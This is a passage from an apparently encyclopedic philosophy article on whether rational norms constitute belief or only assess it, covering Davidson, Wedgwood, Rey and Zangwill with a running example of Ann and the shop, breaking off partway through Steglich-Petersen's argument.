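# Do Rational Norms Define Belief or Only Assess It?

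## What it means to say that belief is subject to norms

The claim that belief is normative connects what beliefs are with how people ought to believe. Hardly anyone denies that a belief can be criticized for being false, resting on poor evidence, or clashing with something else the same person believes. Some philosophers hold that norms are also part of what makes a mental state a belief. Others think that beliefs are ordinary psychological states which people then judge by norms, much as they judge a bridge by the weight it can bear. McHugh and Whiting, in *Recent Work on the Normativity of Belief*, use "Normativism" only for the claim that being subject to norms belongs to the essence of belief. They add that arguments for this claim are surprisingly rare, given how popular it is.

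### Attitudes and their contents

A belief is a propositional attitude, a mental state directed at a proposition. A proposition is something that can be true or false, such as the claim that the shop on the corner is open. If one person believes that the shop is open and another only hopes so, their mental states represent the same thing, and so have the same content, but they take different attitudes to it. Beliefs and desires also differ in what philosophers call direction of fit. A false belief has failed to match the world, whereas the world has so far failed to match an unsatisfied desire.

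As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* explains, people make sense of one another all the time by attributing beliefs and desires. If Jay wants to avoid Sally and has heard that she will be at tonight's party, anyone who knows this will expect him to stay away. Explaining, predicting and guiding people in this way is usually called folk psychology.

A norm can apply to an attitude or to a content. "Do not believe that the shop is open without evidence" is a norm on believing. It does not apply to hoping, because nobody makes a mistake by hoping, without evidence, that the shop is open, even though the content is the same. A norm on content would have to apply to every attitude with that content. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Normativity of Meaning and Content* (2009) defines content normativism as the view that a mental state has a given content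 only if some rule, or system of rules, is in force for it. These rules govern the use of concepts. On that view, nobody could believe or hope anything about shops unless some rules applied to their use of the concept.

One can accept that there are norms on believing without accepting that there are norms on content. Paul Boghossian has argued that norms on believing lead to norms on content, because nobody could understand what content is without understanding its role in belief. Critics reply that understanding what a content is seems to be different from understanding what it is to take an attitude to it. It may even be that the only norms are on belief, and that content merely looks normative because beliefs have it.

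### Kinds of norm

The word "norm" covers both prescriptions and standards of value. A prescription requires, forbids or permits something: believe only what is true. A standard of value marks things as good, bad, justified and so on, without yet directing anyone to do anything: true beliefs are good to have. Norms of either kind may be absolute, or they may be pro tanto, so that other considerations can outweigh them. (The "evaluative reading" described below takes its name from assessment in general, by whichever kind of norm. It is not a claim about value.)

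Some norms are instrumental and bind only people with a certain goal. You ought to heat a hut if you want to make it habitable, but you may leave it cold if you don't care. Much of the appeal of true belief could be instrumental, since someone who wants milk will do better if she knows when the shop shuts. Normativists, however, usually have in mind a norm that applies to believers whatever they want. Schnurr (2017) discusses a complication at length in *The Unruly Mind*. If believing something by its nature involves aiming at the truth, then every believer has that aim, and an instrumental norm would hold for all of them.

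The distinction between regulative and constitutive rules causes the most trouble. A regulative rule governs something that people could do without it, as speed limits govern driving. A constitutive rule helps to create the activity it governs. John Searle thought that constitutive rules typically have the form "in context C, doing X counts as doing Y", as when putting the puck in the net counts as scoring. But ice hockey's rule against spearing (jabbing an opponent with the stick) is a plain prohibition, and it is also constitutive of the game. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy therefore uses a broader definition, on which rules are constitutive of an activity if nobody can engage in it unless the rules are in force. A player who spears someone on purpose is still playing hockey, and the referee penalizes him because the rule is still in force. The entry's endnotes, *Notes to The Normativity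 of Meaning and Content*, warn that writers often conflate these distinctions and overlook that a prescription can be constitutive.

"In force" can mean several things. A rule might be in force for someone because she tries to follow it, or because she accepts it even when she breaks it. Or it might apply to her whatever she thinks of it, as the laws of a state do. Anyone who holds that norms make belief possible has a reason to favor the third sense. Trying to follow a rule, or accepting one, already seems to involve a belief or an intention about the rule. If so, an account of belief that relied on either would presuppose belief.

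Two norms dominate discussions of belief. One is a norm of truth, which starts from belief's correctness condition, that a belief is correct if and only if its content is true. Philosophers dispute whether "correct" already expresses a norm here or only sorts beliefs into the true and the false. The other is the rational requirement, a norm on which attitudes a person should have given their other attitudes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Rationality* (2023) opens with someone who believes that he is a great cook, that great cooks never overcook eggs, and that he has overcooked the eggs. These beliefs are irrational in combination, and an observer can see this without checking the eggs or having a view about which belief is wrong.

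### Four theses about Ann

Ann believes that the shop is open, that if the shop is open, the lights are on, and that the lights are off. She may have decent grounds for each belief on its own (the hours printed on the door, the owner's habits, a dark window), but the three beliefs cannot all be true.

Her trouble can be put more exactly with a requirement that Müller, in *Minimal Rationality*, writes out. Where p and q are any propositions:

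Rationality requires that [if S believes that p, and S believes that if p then q, then S believes that q].

The brackets show that "requires" governs the whole conditional (philosophers say that it takes wide scope), so Ann can comply by coming to believe that the lights are on, by giving up her belief that the shop is open, or by giving up her belief about what an open shop looks like. A narrow-scope version would require her, given her first two beliefs, to believe that the lights are on, whether or not the window is dark. But even on the wide-scope version, she cannot coherently keep all three of her beliefs. If she keeps them and adds the belief that the lights are on, she complies with Müller's requirement but has two beliefs that contradict each other.

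On the evaluative reading, Ann has her three beliefs because of facts about her that involve no norms. Glüer and Wikforss (2013), in *Aiming at Truth*, sketch one possible account of such facts, on which a belief is a state with a distinctive functional role. It responds to evidence and supplies reasons for action and for further beliefs. Ann, for example, formed a belief by reading the sign on the door, and that belief gave her a reason to set off with her shopping bag. She ought not to combine the three beliefs, but that is a separate matter from her having them. McHugh and Whiting quote Gideon Rosen's summary of this picture, on which the facts about belief are "constituted entirely from non-normative materials" and an independent body of norms then applies to them. Papineau (1999) accepts that there are many truths about how people ought to judge, but derives all of them from moral or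 personal values.

The evaluative reading allows norms to hold without exception, even necessarily. McHugh and Whiting use pleasure as an example. If people ought to promote whatever is pleasurable, this is presumably a necessary truth, but nobody would conclude that pleasure is itself normative. Similarly, it could be a necessary truth that Ann ought to revise her beliefs without this being part of what her beliefs are.

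The consequence view ties the norm more closely to the belief. Zangwill (2009) accepts this view in *Normativity and the Metaphysics of Mind*, where he calls it Weak Normative Essentialism. On this view, the nature of Ann's beliefs is not normative, but any state with that nature necessarily places its owner under rational requirements. She falls under the requirement to revise because of what she believes, and a state that generated no such requirements would not be a belief. Zangwill relies on Kit Fine's distinction between what something consists in and what follows from that. Schnurr repeats Fine's example that, given what Socrates is, it follows that he is either a human or an amphibian, but no account of what he is would mention amphibians. The tie between belief and its norms is meant to be much closer than that. Still, the consequence view differs only slightly from an evaluative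 reading with necessary norms. The difference is whether the norm is explained by the nature of belief itself or by a separate principle, as in the case of pleasure.

On the subjection version, Ann's believing that the shop is open just is her being under certain rational requirements, including the requirement not to combine that belief with the other two. Zangwill calls this Strong Normative Essentialism, and held it before he moved to the weaker view. On this view, her state has no further, non-normative nature that makes it a belief and gives rise to the requirements. As Zangwill stresses, being subject to a rational norm implies neither meeting it nor being disposed to meet it. Ann can therefore notice that her three beliefs clash, do nothing about it, and still hold all three. The same is true on the consequence view.

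It does not hold on the conformity version, which Müller calls Constitutivism and traces to Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett, among others. On this version, a mental state counts as an attitude only if it satisfies certain requirements of rationality. How strict the thesis is depends on which requirements those are. If they included every requirement of consistency, Ann could not have the three beliefs together, and anyone who said she did would be wrong. Perhaps she would only be guessing that the shop is open. This seems far too strict, since people are in Ann's position every day. A much laxer version rules out only the crudest failures. Müller reports W. V. Quine's thought that nobody could intelligibly be said to believe an explicit contradiction of the form "p and not-p", and Ann passes that test, since none of her beliefs has that form.

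A version about dispositions lies between these. On this version, Ann counts as a believer so long as she tends to correct such clashes when she notices them. Ralph Wedgwood's view, that believing involves dispositions to think rationally, is close to this one. If Ann noticed the clash and was unmoved, and was just as unmoved by every other clash in her thinking, defenders of the conformity version would say that she has no beliefs about the shop at all.

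### Three questions that separate the theses

The four theses differ on whether the norm is essential to belief, whether the norm explains belief or belief explains the norm, and whether a believer must meet the norm or only be subject to it.

| Thesis | Is the norm essential to belief? | Which comes first in explanation? | What must be true of a believer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluative reading | No | Neither: the norm has its source elsewhere | Nothing normative |
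| Consequence view | Yes, as something that follows from the nature of belief | The belief | She is under the norm |
| Subjection version | Yes, as what belief consists in | The norm | She is under the norm |
| Conformity version | Yes | The rational pattern that the norm describes | She meets the norm, or is disposed to |

The entry for the subjection version in the third column needs a qualification. Zangwill states the thesis as an identity, and if having a belief and being under requirements are the same thing, then strictly neither explains the other. The thesis does clearly exclude the view that Ann is under the requirements because of what she believes. Philosophers who say that belief consists in being under norms usually want to claim more than an identity, namely that the norms explain the belief.

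The word "constitutive" tends to hide these differences, which can make arguments go wrong. Psychologists have plenty of evidence that people reason badly. This evidence is a problem for the view that believers must mostly meet rational norms but, as McHugh and Whiting observe, it does not count against the claim that believers are subject to those norms.

The theses run from the weakest tie between belief and norms to the most demanding condition on believers, but each does not always imply the one before it. The conformity version, for instance, does not imply the subjection version. States might have to cohere in a certain way to be beliefs even if nobody is obliged to make them cohere. Some philosophers doubt that people ought to aim for coherence. *Structural rationality and the separateness of requirements* (2026) concedes that coherence requirements may have no normative significance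 by themselves, and defends them as part of a wider set of norms that includes responding to evidence. Zangwill settles the matter by definition, since he uses "norm" in a way that implies an ought.

The last column of the table also bears on the difference between being irrational and being arational. An irrational thinker is subject to rational norms and fails to meet them, whereas a stone is arational because the norms do not apply to it. On the consequence view and the subjection version, Ann remains a believer however irrational she becomes. On the conformity version, enough irrationality would make her arational, because someone who meets too few of the requirements no longer has any beliefs that could be irrational.

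### Norms that determine content and norms that content brings with it

In 2009, Glüer and Wikforss drew a related distinction that much of the later debate uses. Norms are content-determining if a state has its content at least partly because those norms are in force. Norms are content-engendered if they follow from the state's content. For example, a state that represents the shop as open affects what the person in that state ought to do or think. The original paper treated the two claims as incompatible, because the first explains content by norms and the second explains norms by content. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy now uses "engendered" more loosely, for any view on which content has normative consequences, whatever the source of that content. A philosopher can accept both claims in this looser sense.

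The consequence view parallels the claim about engendered norms, and the subjection version parallels the claim about determining norms. The parallel is imperfect because Zangwill's theses are about attitudes, while the 2009 distinction is about content. Someone could hold that causal links between Ann and the shop settle what her state is about, while norms settle that it is a belief and not a hope. A defender of determining norms also has more to explain, because they need both a list of the norms that apply to Ann and a principle that leads from those norms to the particular contents of her states.

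Davidson's principle of charity illustrates the conformity version, but philosophers disagree about whether the principle is a norm. On his view, the right interpretation of a speaker is the one that makes her beliefs and actions as coherent, and her beliefs as true, as possible overall. An interpreter can credit Ann with three clashing beliefs about the shop only if enough of the rest of her thinking is coherent. Many readers have taken the principle to be a norm that determines content. Glüer and Wikforss are among those who disagree. On their reading, the principle specifies what it is for a state to have content. They conclude that it cannot also be a norm, because such a specification does not prescribe what anyone ought to do.

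### What eliminativists deny

Eliminativism is the view that there are no propositional attitudes, so talk of beliefs is mistaken. Paul Churchland and Stephen Stich, its best-known defenders in the 1980s, treated folk psychology as a theory for predicting and explaining behavior, and held that the sciences of the mind and brain might show it to be false. If Ann's beliefs are states with a certain causal role, research could in principle show that she has none by finding that nothing in her plays that role. It is much less clear what research would have to find to show this if believing is a matter of being under rational requirements.

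## Belief as a disposition to think rationally

On the conformity version, Ann must be rational to some degree to believe anything about the shop. Donald Davidson reached a view of this kind by asking how anyone could interpret another person, and Ralph Wedgwood reaches a milder one by asking what it takes to have a concept.

### The principle of charity

An interpreter who does not know Ann's language hears her say the same few words whenever she passes a lit shop. The meaning of her words depends partly on what she believes about the shop, but the interpreter has to learn what she believes largely from what she says. Without some limit on what she might believe, her words could mean anything. Davidson's solution was the principle of charity, on which the interpreter assumes from the start that Ann's beliefs are largely true and coherent. The interpreter can still find out that Ann is wrong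 about something, but only after crediting her with enough true beliefs to determine what she is wrong about.

So far, the principle of charity might just be good advice for interpreters. Gibson (2010), in *Freud, Modularity, and the Principle of Charity*, separates a heuristic reading of the principle, on which it guides us in finding out what people think, from a constitutive reading, on which it limits what they can think. Only the constitutive reading supports the conformity version. Davidson reached the constitutive reading by adding the premise that there is nothing more to what a speaker believes than a fully informed interpreter could learn. Anyone who thinks that Ann has her beliefs whether or not an interpreter could work them out will reject that premise, and without it charity is again only advice.

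How much rationality the principle demands also matters. Gibson finds both a "Maximization" and a "Threshold" principle in Davidson's early papers. The conformity version needs only a threshold, which can be low. In a paper also called *Minimal Rationality*, Christopher Cherniak (1981) argues that someone with far from perfect powers of deduction can have a system of beliefs and desires.

### What it takes to have the concept "if"

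Wedgwood's argument doesn't rely on an interpreter. He set it out in his book *The Nature of Normativity* (2007), defended it the same year in an exchange with Georges Rey, and returned to it in a 2009 handbook chapter, "The Normativity of the Intentional", where "intentional" means having content. His central thesis, as McPherson (2009) reports it in *Unnatural Normativity?*, is that it is essential to every concept and every type of attitude that standards of correctness and rationality tend to causally regulate the thinking of anyone who has that concept or attitude.

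Concepts are the components of contents. Ann's belief that if the shop is open, the lights are on involves the concepts "shop", "open" and "if", among others. On Wedgwood's view, which Jonathan Cohen summarizes in his introduction to McLaughlin and Cohen's *Contemporary Debates in Philosophy of Mind* (2023), two things make a concept the concept it is. The first is its correctness condition, which is its contribution to the truth or falsity of whole thoughts. The second is a set of basic principles about which ways of using it are rational. Under the principles for "and", it is rational to infer p from "p and q", but not to infer "p and q" from p alone.

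The two parts are connected, because the rational role settles what the concept refers to. Schroeder explains how in his 2008 review *The Nature of Normativity*. Anyone who believes "p and q" is rationally required to believe p and to believe q. Many possible meanings would make those inferences valid, including "p and q, and it is Tuesday". According to the theory, the concept refers to the weakest of these meanings, which is plain conjunction. If we apply the same rule to a concept whose whole role is modus ponens, the inference from p and "if p then q" to q, we get a meaning on which "if p then q" is false when p is true and q is false, and true otherwise. Many philosophers think that the English "if" means more than this, so its role may have to include more than modus ponens.

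This explains how a concept could have a rational role, but not yet why Ann must be inclined to reason in accordance with that role in order to have the concept. Wedgwood first claims that a person's dispositions, perhaps together with those of her community, determine which concepts and attitudes she has. He then claims that only her essentially rational dispositions count. Holists, by contrast, think that all of Ann's dispositions to use "if", including her tendencies to make mistakes, help determine what she means by it.

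Wedgwood has three reasons. First, it would be implausible to credit someone with the concept "if" when she had no disposition to use it rationally. Second, someone could have the concept without any disposition to use it irrationally. Third, having a concept is an ability, and just as a tendency to sing flat is no part of being able to sing, a tendency to reason badly with "if" should be no part of understanding it. In *On the nature of normativity*, an interview with Marshall, he likewise denies that understanding a term could ever require mistaken views of the world.

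Wedgwood's case for his restriction depends mostly on the claim about ability, as McPherson notes. A holist can accept the other two reasons. Even if nobody needs bad habits to have the concept "if", a person's bad habits might still help to determine which concept she has. But the restriction also makes it easier to explain mistakes. If everything that Ann was disposed to do with "if" helped to fix its meaning, it would be hard to see how she could ever misuse it. Saul Kripke raised a problem of this kind for theories that explain meaning by dispositions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes him as making a normative demand, that whatever fact gives a word its meaning must imply how the word ought to be applied. Wedgwood can meet this demand and still explain meaning by dispositions, because he has already excluded the bad ones.

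So anyone who has the concept "if" has some disposition to accept inferences by modus ponens. Wedgwood makes a parallel claim about attitudes. On his view, Ann's state is a belief that the shop is open, and not a hope, because it is subject to different standards than a hope would be and she is disposed, to some extent, to manage it by those standards. His arguments about logical words do not establish this claim by themselves, since hopes and beliefs can have the same logical structure.

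### Dispositions that fail to show

Wedgwood can accept the evidence that people often reason badly, because a disposition can be present without showing itself. McPherson's examples are a vase that is still fragile while packing material keeps it from breaking, and someone who likes to wear green but leaves a green paisley shirt in the drawer because he avoids paisley. In the same way, tiredness might mask Ann's disposition to reason by modus ponens, and a strong wish to find the shop open might compete with it. Wedgwood (2007), in *Normativism defended*, treats such dispositions as *ceteris paribus* laws, which hold when other things are equal, as they are not when Ann reasons badly.

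This defense could be too easy. If anything that keeps Ann from drawing the conclusion counts as interference, then no behavior could ever show that she lacks the disposition. We can test the vase independently by unwrapping it and dropping it. We can test Ann in a similar way by waiting until she has slept, putting the question in simpler words, or pointing out what she has overlooked. If she then draws the conclusion, we can reasonably think that she had the disposition all along. If she never draws it under any conditions that we can describe without mentioning her success, it becomes very hard to believe that she has the disposition.

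McPherson thinks a permanently blocked disposition would not be enough for having a concept anyway. In his example, Aphrodite has the right disposition for "or", but so many other dispositions mask it or compete with it that she always uses the word roughly as other people use "and". On Wedgwood's account, she has the concept "or". It seems much more natural to say that she does not, and a holist can say so.

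### Having the concept without the disposition

Some people reject basic rules of logic, which raises the question of whether someone could have the concept and lack the disposition. In 1985 the philosopher Vann McGee published an apparent counterexample to modus ponens, set just before the 1980 US presidential election. Ronald Reagan, a Republican, was well ahead of the Democrat Jimmy Carter, and another Republican, John Anderson, was a distant third. It was reasonable to believe that a Republican would win. It was also reasonable to believe that if a Republican won, then if Reagan did not win, Anderson would. Modus ponens yields the conclusion that if Reagan did not win, Anderson would. But nobody had reason to believe that, since Carter was in second place.

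McGee plainly understood the word "if". Wedgwood has a good answer to cases like this. He says that a thinker who rejects a logical law for theoretical reasons usually keeps the general disposition and departs from it only in particular places. McGee's doubts were about conditionals that contain other conditionals, so he had no reason to hesitate over Ann and her shop.

McPherson's character Athena is more of a problem, because by stipulation she has lost the general disposition that Wedgwood considers essential to "or", which is to accept "p or q" whenever one accepts either part. She used to understand "or" like everyone else. Then a persuasive but confused logician convinced her that one may infer "p or q" only when one accepts both p and q, and with practice she came to reason that way without effort. Yet she still seems to be using the concept, though in a badly misguided way.

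Wedgwood's account allows some exceptions, but not enough. He lets the dispositions of a person's community help fix her concepts, so Athena might borrow hers from people who use "or" properly. But she doesn't defer to those people; she thinks they are wrong and has arguments for her view. He also requires only that a thinker's dispositions approximate the rational pattern. But the pattern closest to Athena's is the one for "and", which isn't what she means by "or". Besson (2010), in *Understanding the Logical Constants and Dispositions*, objects more generally that accounts of this kind conflict with what look like perfectly adequate ways of showing that one understands a word such as "if".

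McPherson suggests that Athena keeps the concept because of her history and because the rest of her mind works well. Someone who just decided one day to use "or" by her strange rule would be introducing a new and confused concept. This seems right, and it changes which conformity version is worth defending. Wedgwood looks for a little rationality in the use of each concept, but Athena's case suggests that a thinker can fail completely with one concept as long as she is rational enough elsewhere. That is closer to the overall threshold that Cherniak and some of Davidson's remarks describe.

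### Why Wedgwood describes the disposition in normative terms

Even if every believer had rational dispositions, it would not follow that belief is normative, because the dispositions might be ordinary causal tendencies that we happen to admire. Wedgwood therefore needs to show that we cannot say what these dispositions are without normative terms. The example of Ann's dark window illustrates his argument well.

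If her disposition were simply to believe q whenever she believes p and "if p then q", she would conclude that the lights are on even while looking at an unlit shop. That is not a rational way to use "if". The rational disposition is to believe q on those grounds unless she ought to give up one of them instead. The description of the disposition itself therefore includes the word "ought".

One could try to replace the normative condition on Ann's disposition with a list: she is disposed to draw the conclusion unless she can see that it is false, or a trustworthy friend denies it, or she learns that the sign on the door is out of date, and so on. Wedgwood grants that someone could have a separate disposition for each item, and that together these would produce the same behavior. But it could then be a fluke that she had them all, and he suggests that exercising dispositions she has together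 by luck may not count as thinking rationally. The items belong together because each bears on what she ought to believe. In *The normative force of reasoning*, Wedgwood (2006) accepts a consequence of an account along these lines, that certain normative facts have effects, and argues that this is compatible with a plausible naturalism about the mind.

The argument from flukes overlooks the possibility that a single mechanism produces all the dispositions on the list without responding to any fact about what Ann ought to believe. Suppose that she holds each belief with some degree of confidence, that new information raises or lowers her confidence, and that when three beliefs clash she drops the one she is least confident in. The window, the friend and the sign would then all affect her in the same way, and it would not be a fluke that she has all these dispositions. A defender of Wedgwood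 could reply that only some ways of raising and lowering confidence are rational, and that we need normative terms to say which. We do need normative terms to call them rational, but it is less clear that we need them to describe how the mechanism works.

According to McPherson, Wedgwood concedes that it may be possible in principle to specify every rational disposition in purely intentional terms, by mentioning only what people believe and how one belief leads to another. The specification would be enormously complicated, because it would have to cover everything that could defeat an inference. Wedgwood says that this would not "trivialize" the normativity of the intentional. McPherson finds the remark hard to interpret, but his best guess is that Wedgwood means that only some of a person's dispositions would determine her concepts even then, so holism would still be false. But one can reject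 holism without thinking that the relevant dispositions are normative.

### Rey's alternative

*Resisting normativism in psychology* (Rey, 2007) defines normativism as the claim that any adequate theory of intentional states involves considerations of value that the natural sciences do not essentially involve. We can find out whether fish sleep without judging anyone's rationality, but if normativism is true, we can't find out whether somebody *thinks* that fish sleep without making such a judgment. Rey sees no good reason to treat psychology so differently from the study of fish.

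He proposes that other kinds of connections, some of them causal, give our thoughts their contents. Jerry Fodor, for example, argued that a concept refers to whatever causes the basic uses of it, on which mistaken uses depend. A film set can make Ann think "there's a shop", but only because real shops make her think so. Real shops would have that effect even if film sets never fooled her. Fodor uses this one-way dependence to separate errors from correct uses, without appealing to any norm.

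Other connections hold between concepts. Rey calls these analytic, meaning that they hold because of what the concepts are, as with "bachelor" and "unmarried". In his view, the supposed norms for "if" are analytic connections, which a theory of word meaning should describe. He also separates a person's competence with a concept from how rationally she performs with it. Ann's grasp of "if" might include a link from p and "if p then q" to q. Whether she follows the link on a particular occasion depends on her memory, her mood and whether something distracts her. Whether she ought to follow it is a separate question. Rives (2005), whose dissertation Rey supervised, develops a theory of this type, on which a concept's role in inference helps make it the concept it is, but without any constitutive tie to rationality.

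If Rey is right, we should be able to explain people's actions by their attitudes even when those people are not rational. Grüne-Yanoff's *Action Explanations Are Not Inherently Normative* offers three such explanations. It also argues that the rules we use to organize other people's attitudes differ from rational requirements in what justifies them and whom they are for. Presumably, the rules are for the person doing the explaining and are justified by how well they work, whereas a rational requirement applies to the thinker.

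Rey also has several complaints about normativism. One is that nobody has seriously worked out which norms go with which concepts. Schroeder, who greatly admires Wedgwood's book, lends this some support. He points out that the theory needs adjusting as it moves from "not" to "ought" to "permissible", and that it is unclear how it would handle ordinary descriptive words or names. For example, stating the basic rules of rationality for "shop" is much harder than stating a rule for "and".

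Rey also objects that much of the mind seems not to be governed by rational norms. Gibson develops this objection with the idea of a module, a component of the mind that works in relative isolation. Freud's "id" would be a very irrational module that deals in wishes and imagined satisfactions. Gibson thinks the objection requires only that such a module be scientifically possible, whether or not Freud was right, because normativism was supposed to rule it out in advance. Wedgwood's account, however, concerns dispositions of the whole person and leaves the underlying mechanisms to empirical psychology. Gibson considers and rejects this sort of reply, but it does protect Wedgwood's claim about people like Ann, who has rational dispositions whatever else goes on inside her.

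Wedgwood answers Rey's positive proposal with the same division of labor. Psychology can discover what makes it possible for Ann to reason with "if", but another creature could have the same concept with quite different mechanisms. Ann and this creature would share a rational ability, which Wedgwood thinks we can identify by reflection. Rey suspects that such reflection is unreliable. Following W. V. O. Quine, he worries that an inference may seem essential to a concept only because it is deeply ingrained in us.

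Rey's view faces a difficulty too. Suppose that Ann also can't think of the number thirteen without thinking of bad luck. She may make that association as automatically as she infers by modus ponens, yet it is not part of the concept "thirteen". Wedgwood can explain the difference by saying that the association is not rational. Rey has to explain it in psychological terms. He could perhaps adapt Fodor's idea and say that the rest of Ann's use of "if" depends on its link to modus ponens, while her use of "thirteen" would survive without the superstition. Whether human minds are organized this way is an empirical question.

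But rationality alone does not determine which inferences a concept requires on Wedgwood's view either. It is rational to infer that a shop probably has a till, but someone can have the concept "shop" without having heard of tills. That is why he appeals only to the *basic* rules of rationality for each concept. A rule is presumably basic because of its role in explaining our grasp of the concept. If so, Wedgwood relies on much the same explanatory notion as Rey, and it is less clear what the word "rational" adds.

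### Norms in belief, or in our description of it

Wedgwood's argument would show that norms are part of what belief is if there were no complete non-normative description of what Ann's disposition responds to. A fuse does have such a description. An electrician might say that it melts when the current is higher than it ought to be, which covers every case in a few words and explains why somebody installed it. But the fuse melts at about 20 amps, and that figure is a complete account of what it responds to. No philosopher has listed everything that can defeat an inference, and the list may have no end, which gives Wedgwood's argument some support. However, a normative description can be indispensable to people with limited time and patience without telling us what the thing described consists in, and Wedgwood's concession allows that a complete non-normative description may exist.

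He could respond that such a description would show what rationality is rather than eliminate it. McPherson notes this option, on which being rational would just be having the relevant complex dispositions. Norms would then still figure in the nature of belief, as H2O figures in the nature of water. But an ordinary causal psychology would not have to leave out anything about belief, and Rey could accept nearly all of this view.

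A further problem is that Wedgwood needs the rationality of modus ponens to explain the meaning of "if", when on the face of it the meaning explains the rationality. Modus ponens seems rational because, given what "if" means, q is true whenever p and "if p then q" are true. In the terms of the previous section, this makes the norm content-engendered. Schroeder asks why, on Wedgwood's view, these inferences and not others are the rational ones for a given thinker. The answer can't be what her concept of "if" refers to, because the inferences were supposed to explain that. Wedgwood answers that some of her physical properties necessitate it, but he sees no need to say which properties or why, so he asserts the order of explanation more than he defends it.

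None of this depends on whether attributing a belief to Ann amounts to telling her to do anything. Laurier argues in *What does intentional normativism require?* that a judgment can be normative because it essentially involves a normative concept, even if it has no force as a directive. Wedgwood's thesis could be true in this weak sense. But the concession suggests that one could in principle describe the dispositions without the normative concept, in which case the concept would not be essential. Wedgwood's argument makes it plausible that believers generally have some dispositions that are in fact rational, and that normative language is much the best way for us to pick those dispositions out. It does not show that they are dispositions to believe because they are rational.

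Someone who wants norms to play a more fundamental part in defining belief might drop dispositions altogether. In Akeel Bilgrami's *Self Knowledge and Resentment*, a belief is a commitment. If I believe that there is a table in front of me, I ought to believe that there is something in front of me, whether or not I actually do. If a person keeps failing to act as a disposition would lead her to, we have reason to doubt that she has it. But she can still have a commitment however often she fails to live up to it, because a norm can apply to people who don't follow it.

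## Belief as a state that places its owner under rational requirements

If norms can apply to people who ignore them, an account of belief can appeal to norms without assuming that believers reason well. Nick Zangwill developed such an account, which he calls Normative Essentialism, in papers of 1998, 2005 and 2010 (the last, *Normativity and the Metaphysics of Mind*, appeared online in 2009). Its central claim is that some normative properties, such as making another attitude rational, are essential to the attitudes that have them. When Ann sees the dark window, for example, her experience makes it rational for her to believe that the window is dark. In Zangwill's view, a state that did not make this belief rational would not be an experience of that kind.

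### Requirements between attitudes

These norms are all rational requirements, which Zangwill calls "horizontal" because they hold between attitudes. A belief's truth is a "vertical" matter, between the belief and the world, and plays no part in the theory. Suppose the owner has the lights on behind a thick blind. Ann's belief that the lights are off is then false, but she has broken no horizontal norm by forming it. Many critics of normativism argue that truth is not a norm, and Zangwill could agree with them.

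The requirements apply to Ann because of the attitudes she has, which makes them harder to specify than one might expect. A wide-scope requirement, such as the one Müller writes out, applies to everyone, including people who have never heard of the shop, so Ann's belief can't be what places her under it. Her belief has to place her under some requirement that she would not otherwise be under, perhaps to believe nothing incompatible with the shop's being open. But if beliefs impose requirements like that, each pair of Ann's three beliefs requires her to give up the third. She would have to give up all three, when giving up one would be enough to make her beliefs consistent. It would also be strange if a belief she had picked up for no good reason could oblige her to accept whatever followed from it.

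Both problems are less serious if the requirements are pro tanto, as Zangwill says they are. Each of Ann's beliefs then counts to some extent against the others, and she has to work out which to give up. Zangwill's own example is someone who seems to see a dagger but knows that he is hallucinating. The experience still makes it rational to some extent to believe that there is a dagger, although all things considered he should not. One might think instead that his knowledge cancels this support altogether, but Zangwill can't easily allow that, because an essential property of an experience can't disappear while the experience continues.

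A person can be under a requirement without any tendency to meet it. Many burglars, for example, have no disposition to act on their moral duty not to steal. So Wedgwood has to explain bad reasoning as interference with a good disposition, but Zangwill does not. Ann also doesn't need voluntary control over her beliefs to be under rational requirements. People usually can't choose their emotions, but we still call some emotions irrational.

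Different attitudes bring different rational requirements. If Ann wants milk and believes that the shop is open, it is rational for her to set out, but not if she only supposes that it is open, to see what would follow. Lacking this requirement can't be all that distinguishes supposing from other attitudes, because several others lack it too. Zangwill suggests that supposing also makes a positive difference to what is rational. When Ann supposes that the shop is open and derives a contradiction with her other beliefs, it becomes rational for her to conclude that the shop is closed.

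### From the strong form to the weak form

In 1998 Zangwill held the subjection version, Strong Normative Essentialism. By 2005 he had replaced it with the weak form, the consequence view, on which the requirements follow from what the attitude is. Kit Fine calls what a thing consists in its constitutive essence, and its consequential essence also includes what follows from that. For example, a triangle on a flat surface consists of three straight sides that enclose a space, and it follows that its angles add up to 180 degrees. Rational requirements are like the three sides on the strong form and more like the angle sum on the weak form. The weak form therefore holds that every belief is necessarily subject to these requirements, although believing does not consist in them.

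Zangwill changed his position mainly because of the order of explanation. If somebody asks why Ann ought to think again about the shop, the natural answer is that she believes three things that can't all be true. It would be very odd to say that she believes them because she ought to think again. The strong form doesn't quite commit anyone to saying that, but it rules out the natural answer, because it treats her having those beliefs and her being under the requirement as the same fact, and a fact can't explain itself. Zangwill therefore calls the strong form a revisionary doctrine, and sees no reason to accept the revision unless something else favors it.

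The weak form also helps with a puzzle about mind and body. Anyone who understands the word "bad" knows that bad things are bad because of their other features. If beliefs were normative properties, and this were part of our concept of belief, then anyone who understood the word "belief" should similarly know that beliefs depend on something else. But, as Simon Blackburn pointed out, many people think the mind can survive the destruction of the body, and they don't seem to be misusing any words. Zangwill is not satisfied with the reply that beliefs must depend on something, perhaps a soul, because theists who think that mind is the most basic thing in the universe are not misusing words either. On the weak form, the requirements depend on the belief, and whether the belief depends on anything further is a separate question.

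So Zangwill's final view is not constitutive in the strict sense. He says that the nature of attitudes is non-normative, but that it is essential to them that this nature generates norms. He doesn't say what the nature is, and in the 2005 paper he found it puzzling. This is a significant gap, because the nature has to make Ann's state a belief and not a hope. Requirements might still be a reliable sign of which attitude she has, but they would no longer make it that attitude. Someone who thinks that belief has a distinctive functional role could fill the gap with that role, and would then disagree with Zangwill only about whether the requirements follow from it.

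### Two arguments from the Because Constraint

Asbjørn Steglich-Petersen's *Against essential mental normativity again* defends two arguments against Normative Essentialism that he first published in 2008. Both rely on the Because Constraint, a principle that Zangwill himself named and accepts. In Steglich-Petersen's version, anyone who makes a normative judgment must be ready, if challenged, to support it with a non-normative one. A driver who calls her car good but denies that anything about its engine, price or comfort makes it good seems not to understand the word "good". Zangwill's *Moral Dependence and Natural Properties* illustrates the constraint with Caligula. If Caligula did something bad, something must have made it bad, perhaps his pleasure in causing pain for its own sake, and anyone who judges that it was bad should accept this. The same applies to good coffee makers and illegally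 parked cars.

The first argument runs as follows:

1. If norms constitute attitudes, and people can know this just by understanding what attitudes are, then anyone who attributes an attitude makes a normative judgment.
2. Anyone who makes a normative judgment must be ready to support it with non-normative facts that make it true.
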